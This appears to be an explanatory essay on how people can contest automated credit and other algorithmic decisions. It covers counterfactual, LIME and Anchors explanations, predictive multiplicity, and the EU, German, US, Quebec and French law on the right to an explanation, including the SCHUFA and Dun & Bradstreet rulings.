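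Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 50%, and 70% of the people with certain features would repay. Approving all of them is right given their features, although it is wrong about the 30% who will default. If the model estimates their probability of repaying at 45% and the lender refuses them, every refusal is wrong given their features, even for the people who would have defaulted.

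Neither definition covers whether the lender's standards are fair. An applicant could also object to the cutoff or to the use of a particular feature, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside.

### What a surprising explanation proves

Applicants don't know p(x), but they have rules of thumb about what a sensible lender would do. They think very similar people should get the same decision, a higher income should help, and certain facts, such as large savings, should be enough for an approval. An explanation can reveal that a model breaks one of these rules, and many scholars have assumed that this gives people grounds to contest the decision.

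Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for a larger loan of 1,382.

Something is clearly wrong with this model, but the refusal may still be right. As a rule of thumb, nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision, so if the model treats two of them differently, one of the decisions must be wrong. The researchers prove that a counterfactual explanation combined with this rule establishes an error somewhere near the applicant. They also give a counterexample showing that the error needn't be in her own case.

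In the counterexample, the model has a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repaying equals x, and the cutoff is 0.5. The model's estimate is

p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, otherwise 2 − 2x

An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan, while someone with x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The refused applicant can fairly say that a difference of 0.06 in x shouldn't decide the matter. But the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so neither should get the loan. Correcting the inconsistency would take away the other person's loan and leave her refusal in place.

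LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it gives income a negative weight although a higher income actually makes repayment more likely. If LIME's simple model fits closely enough, the complex model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere nearby. The proof assumes that the features vary independently across the samples, and the fit is close enough if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the simple model's income term. The decisions may still all be right. In the example above, the model's estimate wrongly falls as x rises past 0.5. At x = 0.6 it gives 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it correctly approves the applicant, and its decisions for everyone else within 0.1 of that point are also correct.

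Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about Anchors is less convincing. An anchor might show that a model refuses nearly everyone who has little in their checking account and wants a long loan, while a rule of thumb says that people with large savings should be approved. If the share of nearby cases that fit both descriptions exceeds the anchor's error rate, the model must be wrong about some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this again proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, but their counterexample concerns a person whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If a correct rule without exceptions covers the applicant, then refusing her was wrong given her features, and the anchor isn't needed to show it.

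All three results depend on the rule of thumb being correct, which a lender can often dispute. For example, people with very high incomes sometimes have irregular earnings.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they define contesting by the lower standard. The German counterfactual seems to meet that standard, since a lender that learned of it ought to review the case. The theorems are about the higher standard, and they rule out going directly from a strange explanation to a reversal.

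### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. Developers make many choices for no strong reason, such as the random values from which training starts. Different choices would have produced a different model, about as accurate overall, that might have approved the applicant. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

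Suppose the lender trains 100 of these models on the same problem, and 35 approve the applicant while 65 refuse her. Nobody knows which decision is right given her features, but there are only two possibilities:

| Right decision | Models that are wrong about her | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| approve | the 65 that refuse | 65% |
| refuse | the 35 that approve | 35% |

Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. In general,

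P(a model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This result assumes that the lender's data about her is correct, that the 100 models are random draws from the process that produced the lender's model, and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the rest. The 35% is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and it tends to be slightly too low. If the true split were even, the smaller group would average about 46 of the 100 models.

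The 35% bound applies to the chance that a model drawn at random is wrong about her, not the chance that the refusal is wrong. If refusing her was right, the mistaken models are the 35 that approve. The bound would also be 35% if 65 models approved her and 35 refused, although her case would then be much stronger. A lender should therefore report how many models approve and how many refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, but when most of the models agree with the refusal, it seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

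### Wrong data and evidence the model never saw

An applicant has a much more direct argument if the lender used incorrect data about her. If she proves the error and the model approves her with the correct data, the refusal was wrong. This assumes that the model decides correctly, but a lender can hardly deny that while it continues to use the model.

The mistake has to be large enough to change the decision. Suppose the refused applicant from the loan example proves that the missed payment on her file was somebody else's. Her score rises from 40 to 50, and the lender still refuses her. If the lender's record of her debts is also out of date and she no longer has high debt, correcting both mistakes raises her score to 70 and she gets the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people see the data about them and try a limited number of other inputs in the model.

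Huang and Grote similarly think it would be cheaper and more reliable to ask people to check their files for errors, because a counterfactual reveals a wrong entry only if it includes that feature.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, facts that the model never considered. A student whom a model flags for cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The refused applicant might point out that she has been in her job for more than two years. Based on the past borrowers like her, that would raise her score from 40 to 60, just enough for approval. But only five of those borrowers had been in their jobs that long, and a lender usually has no model for information it doesn't collect, so a person has to judge how much that information matters.

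Freiesleben and colleagues defend this kind of evidence with a theorem. If two models both make the best possible use of their features, the one with more features makes no more mistakes on average. As stated, the theorem holds only for a cutoff of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a probability of repayment above 60%, and every applicant has a 61% chance of repaying. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 39% of them. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups, with a 59% chance of repaying in one and 63% in the other. The lender now refuses the first group and is wrong about 59% of it, and approves the second and is wrong about 37%, which makes 48% overall. The new evidence still slightly reduces the total cost of the lender's mistakes, because a 60% cutoff implies that the lender considers a bad loan worse than a lost customer.

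The theorem's principle requires all the available evidence, but in practice applicants will submit only what helps them. So a lender that accepts overruling evidence will have to ask its own questions.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Counterfactuals are most useful for the ethical objections that the theorems don't cover. Suppose a company's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview if he had been white and otherwise the same. According to Huang and Grote, he can use this counterfactual to demand that the company revoke the decision. He doesn't have to show that the model misjudged his abilities, and it doesn't matter if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

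The difficulty is finding the right counterfactual. A model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Ruling out discrimination therefore means testing every combination of such features, which takes three tests for two features and 31 for five. The company also has an incentive to provide a counterfactual that doesn't incriminate it. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to suggest good ones. The limit protects the model and other people's private information. Freiesleben and colleagues want nearly the same access for checking data, so one system could serve both purposes.

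A counterfactual can also point people toward overruling evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun, but wouldn't if he weren't vegan. The likely reason is that vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and has to avoid getting too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassemia can itself cause anemia and fatigue, so the prediction may be right even if the apparent reason for it doesn't apply.

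### How much do good models disagree?

Multiplicity would be a serious problem if most people's outcomes depended on arbitrary choices in training. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured multiplicity using records from prisons in Catalonia. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy to predict whether people would return to prison within five years, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time.

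In theory, the models could have agreed far less often. If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, and disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. The study's basic models were wrong about 35% of the time. If the errors of 78 such models were spread evenly, everyone would face roughly the same 35–65 split as the loan applicant, and two random models would agree only 54% of the time. In practice, the models tended to be wrong about the same people and disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff.

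Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found more disagreement in American data from the debate over COMPAS. For about 48% of people, at least one of 500 models gave a different prediction from the rest. An exhaustive search that produced more than two million small decision trees raised the figure to 52%. These figures overstate the problem, because one differing model among two million is a very weak sign that a prediction is arbitrary.

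The Catalan figures may instead understate how much models disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues showed that models disagree much more when each is trained on a slightly different sample than when all are trained on identical data. Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same data. They also kept only models that met extra requirements, including similar error rates across groups, which they think may have reduced disagreement. However, some of the experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, and a lender could reasonably refuse to call those equally good.

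Disagreement between models, even when frequent, does no harm if it doesn't affect decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether it affected admissions at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of the applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

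Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on admissions. But the confidence interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of the 4.0% admission rate, so the effect could be large enough to matter to applicants. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score only as a rough guide. The experiment can't show whether they ignored the score or just gave little weight to small differences in it. When a lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 60, no one can discount the score, so the choice of model decides whether an applicant gets the loan whenever two models put her on different sides of the cutoff.

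### Reporting the disagreement or removing it

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose giving every case a conflict ratio, which is the fraction of models in the smaller group. For the refused applicant it is 0.35, the same as the estimate in the multiplicity bound. Institutions would send cases with a high ratio to a person instead of relying on the model. This would take a modest amount of computation for simple models. In a simulation where the researchers knew which cases were truly ambiguous, 200 models trained on resampled data were enough for a good approximation. A ratio of zero is less informative, because the models may be too similar to reveal a conflict or may all make the same mistake.

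Singh and Castillo would settle disagreements between models in the person's favor by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces. They describe this as a built-in appeal, since it automatically grants what a successful objection would have won. Compared with their basic models, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A lender with 100 models that followed the same policy would approve anyone whom at least one model approved. The lender would probably find this too expensive, and could make the policy stricter by training fewer models.

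Another approach is to make the models agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) start with 25 good models and repeatedly pick out the pairs that disagree most. Within each pair, they find the cases where the two differ and check which model did worse on held-out data. They then move that model's predictions toward the true outcomes and toward the average of all the models. On four datasets, this reduced the rate of disagreement by 90% to more than 99%, with only small changes in accuracy.

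Reconciling the models could remove evidence that the refused applicant might have used. Afterwards, all 100 models might refuse her, partly because the procedure had corrected real mistakes and partly because it had pulled the models toward one another. Haghighat and colleagues point out that reducing disagreement doesn't necessarily correct errors that the models share. A lender that reconciles its models should therefore keep a record of the original 35–65 split and disclose it to her if she contests the refusal.

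## What explanation does the law require?

EU law gives people a right to an explanation when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Neither prescribes a technical method such as SHAP, so courts and regulators have had to decide what a sufficient explanation contains.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

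The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, deals with automated decisions mainly in Articles 22 and 15. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such a decision has taken place, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

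Neither article mentions a right to explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals only help interpret the law and aren't binding by themselves. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR entitles people only to general information about how a system works. Lawmakers had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the recital. The phrase about meaningful information also appears in the articles on what companies must tell people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

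State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, take a view close to Selbst and Powles's, since people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand at all. They also note that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into their national laws. Elsewhere in the EU, the dispute lasted until the Court of Justice ruled on two cases about credit scores.

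### When a score counts as a decision

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?* reports that she asked SCHUFA for her data and received only the score and some general information about the calculation. SCHUFA treated the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse accepted this in June 2020, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

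SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied a probability and the bank decided what to do with it. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In the typical case shown in slides by Blasek (2025), a person might learn that the method was logistic regression and that their score was 99.62%, but not which of their data had been used or how much weight each item had.

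In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the bureau would have made no decision and the bank would have had no information to give. The ruling prohibits businesses from giving such scores "a determining role", as Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) put it, unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Those exceptions are narrow. A company can normally process personal data if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, but Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that this isn't enough to authorize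 an automated decision.

### What counts as intelligible

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Austrian authorities found that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer meaningful information, but how much it had to disclose was unclear.

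The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, which largely ended the dispute from 2017. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

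With that suggestion, the court comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The lender could tell the refused applicant that she would have scored 65 without the low income and high debt. But two other pairs of changes would also have got her the loan, and the court didn't say whether the lender has to mention them. In a submission to the German parliament, vzbv points out that the court gave no specific list of the information an explanation must include.

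The SAFE Finance Blog questions whether the court helped consumers by rejecting a right to the formula because it is too complicated for them. An applicant who can't follow a formula could still give it to a consumer organization, whose statisticians might find a mistake that affects thousands of people. A short plain-language explanation is more useful to the applicant but gives the statisticians much less to work with. The GDPR could have entitled her to both, but the judgment concentrates on the plain-language explanation.

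The court ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must hand it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, access shouldn't harm trade secrets, but according to State and colleagues, EU data protection authorities had already advised that companies can't use this protection as an excuse to refuse all information.

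### Germany's four SCHUFA judgments

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied these rulings on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA had already sent each claimant a table of the scores it had shared with businesses over the previous year. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the tables included risk ratings for each type of data, but the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores.

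*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a claimant whose estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answers to inquiries from the same bank. The letter he received didn't explain the differences. A regional court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation of the calculation, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden granted part of it, including the weights.

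*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice agreed that weights can be part of the explanation. When a score was decisive in a business's choice to accept or reject a customer, SCHUFA must disclose its rating for each type of data (such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history) and the relative weight it gave to those ratings. SCHUFA can't refuse just by saying that its method is a business secret. In 2014, the same court had applied older German law and held that people had no right to the formula for weighing the factors, as described in Hunton's *Federal German court rules credit scoring data subject access rights*.

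The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Because rejected customers can't see a bank's internal files, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this presumption to inferring lightning from thunder. In its judgments, the court names six higher regional courts that had demanded too much evidence from consumers.

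SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The Dresden court had ordered it to explain the weights for almost all the scores, without establishing which scores had been decisive. The Federal Court of Justice set that judgment aside, in Rijo's translation, "insofar as it was decided against the defendant", and sent the cases back. The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately, and the claimants have to reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague. They may never get an explanation of their "base scores". SCHUFA calculates these only for the people themselves and no business uses them, so it is doubtful whether Article 15(1)(h) covers them.

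Hubrig objects that people can now find out how a scoring system weighs their data only after they have been refused a loan or an apartment because of it. A similar question arose in Austria after a mail-order company looked up a person's credit rating in 2019. The case concerned whether Article 15(1)(h) requires a specific automated decision, and in June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside a ruling against the credit bureau (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). Hubrig's criticism seems fair for weights, but people can obtain the data a bureau holds on them and correct any wrong entries before they apply for anything.

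The German standard suits models that have a single weight for each factor, such as logistic regression. The invented loan model has no single weight for low income, because low income lowers the score by 10, 17 or 22 points depending on the applicant's other problems. If a court ordered the lender to disclose the weight, the lender could supply a Shapley value of 14.3 or a LIME weight of 15.8, and either would look like the figure the court had asked for. The lender would comply more faithfully by disclosing how the score changes when the problems are absent, individually and in combination.

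Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed score with one based on twelve published criteria. Hubrig notes that a new German provision on scoring was due to take effect on November 20. The new score has also drawn complaints, and vzbv devoted its June report to them.

### New rights in credit and AI law

Since November 20, 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has also applied. Its Article 18(8) covers any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers the refused applicant's 40 before turning her down, the GDPR may not apply, because the decision wasn't solely automated. Under Article 18(8), she can still ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review. Mortgages fall under a separate directive.

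The lender has the duty to explain, which may be difficult when the score comes from a bureau. A bank that knows only the score can't explain much of the logic behind it, so it will probably have to get more information from the bureau by contract.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring, education, public benefits and creditworthiness. It excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

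| Provision | When it applies | Who explains | What they explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | a significant decision is based solely on automated processing | whoever makes the automated decision, including a bureau whose score was decisive | the procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | a credit check involves automated processing of personal data | the lender | the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision |
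| AI Act, Article 86 | a significant decision is based on a listed high-risk system, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | the organization using the system | the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

An organization could arguably satisfy Article 86 without using any method from the technical literature. "The main elements of the decision" might mean the facts and rules a caseworker relied on, and "the role of the AI system" might mean only that its score was one of several considerations. But a court could also read the two phrases together as requiring the organization to give the reasons for the score.

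The date Article 86 starts to apply is unclear too. Amendments in 2026 moved the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal for the delay covered Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the amendments kept that scope, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. But Section 1 contains the rule that makes the Annex III systems high-risk. A lender could argue that until that rule applies, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have said so if they wanted to delay it. The applicant's argument seems stronger, but a court would have to settle the question.

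Enforcement of Article 86 may also be weaker than for the rest of the Act. Breaches of many of the Act's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 86 isn't listed as one of them. Penalties for ignoring it depend on each country's rules.

### Specific reasons in the United States

The US duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, even if an applicant wouldn't see their connection with creditworthiness. Under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor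 counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the cutoff, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

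Shapley values depend on this same choice of reference input. In the loan example, the lowest-scoring approved applicant has only a missed payment and scores 65. If the refused applicant is compared with that applicant, the notice would leave out the missed payment, because both have one. A notice based on the average of all eight kinds of applicant could include it.

The two methods in the commentary depend on awarding points factor by factor, as a traditional scorecard does. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the Act for many lenders, issued a circular on models that don't work this way. The CFPB said that lenders can't use a complex model if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation,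 which may be impossible for some models.

A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the standard reasons on the CFPB's sample form. For example, a lender that refuses someone because of what they buy or where they shop must name the behavior that counted against them, rather than just cite "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B stayed in force, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the agency's statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty. A court could still reach the same conclusion, because the regulation contains no exception for complex models.

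Outside credit, US law on explanations comes mainly from the states. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, but the legislature postponed it and then re-enacted it in a different form, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original act would have covered decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have entitled anyone facing an unfavorable decision to the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI system had contributed. It would also have let them correct wrong data and, in most cases, appeal to a person.

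### Quebec and France

Quebec law has given people a broad right to reasons since September 2023. When an organization makes a decision exclusively by automated processing, it must tell the person so. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The person can correct the information and present their observations to an employee who can review the decision. For the refused applicant, the list of personal information might be the most valuable part of the disclosure, since it would reveal a missed payment that wasn't hers.

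French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. A person can ask how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used and where the data came from. The public body must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to that person's situation, so the person has a right to something close to a local explanation in the technical sense.

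In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that officials may base a decision entirely on an algorithm only if the public body understands the algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person. Officials therefore can't rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without their control and approval. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't revise its rules in that way, but it still seems to fail the council's test if nobody can explain how it treated a particular person.

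### What regulators have punished

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application. The bank's algorithm had rejected a customer with a regular high income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure. The commissioner said the bank should have told him which data and factors had led to his rejection.

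Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case. Its software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, and the company hadn't given them adequate reasons when they asked.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favor of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their role was more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the deactivations and didn't accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold the main factors. The ruling matters to lenders because it means a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software returns.

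In all these cases the company had given too little information about the individual decision. No regulator or court had to judge whether a detailed explanation was faithful to the model. A lender that sent every refused applicant a plausible but wrong list of reasons would be much harder to catch, because the applicants could not tell that the reasons were wrong.

### Do the methods satisfy the law?

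State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge actual explanations. In their invented case, a bank used a random forest to predict each customer's risk and refused anyone with a score of 0.5 or above. The model was trained on credit records from southern Germany. The experts saw three types of explanation. SHAP gave each feature a number, DiCE listed several similar customers who would have been approved, and LORE gave a rule behind the decision and a rule that would have led to the opposite decision.

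Nine experts completed the questionnaire, each answering as if they were the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking information. They disagreed about whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and no method stood out as compliant. Their judgments depended largely on whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights.

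The study had too few participants to show what most lawyers think. It also appeared a month before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, so the experts didn't know that the Court of Justice would look favorably on information about how different data would have changed the result. Knowing this might have improved their opinion of DiCE. But if legal specialists struggled with these explanations, most bank customers would presumably struggle more, and the court requires an explanation that the customer can understand.

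Judges may have trouble as well. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, cite research in which judges found counterfactuals from AI systems unintuitive and of limited help in understanding a legal case. They recommend that explanations also include information about the law, such as a person's right to a review, and information that would be useful as evidence if the person later sues. For the refused applicant, a record of the data the lender used would be such evidence, but a SHAP chart would show a court very little without an expert to interpret it.

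*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues, derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check the advice they receive. Each area required different properties. A director has to judge whether a recommendation is plausible, while a person contesting a decision needs to know what happened in their own case. The paper concluded that existing methods didn't fully meet the requirements of any of these areas, mainly because they couldn't guarantee a correct description of the model and seldom indicated how certain the explanation was.

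Górski goes further and calls explainable AI in law a "regulatory fiction". His example of the credit rejection attributed partly to the applicant's age supports part of this claim, because a lender could comply with a duty to explain the decision without justifying it.

The charge is less convincing when applied to what courts have ordered. The Court of Justice asked for the data a company used and an intelligible account of how it used them, and the German judges asked for ratings and weights that a credit bureau already has. A lender can supply this information for a tabular model, and an applicant can use some of it, such as the fact that age counted, to bring a discrimination claim.

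Górski's criticism applies more strongly when an organization uses a language model to decide. The organization could prompt the model to explain its decision and send the applicant a clear, specific and intelligible letter. But under the Court of Justice's standard, the letter must describe the procedure the organization actually applied, and a model's self-explanation is weak evidence of that. The organization could do better by having the model rate the application on written criteria, recording each rating, and calculating the decision from the ratings with a fixed rule. It could then explain truthfully how the ratings led to a refusal, but it would have the same problem explaining why the model gave a particular rating.
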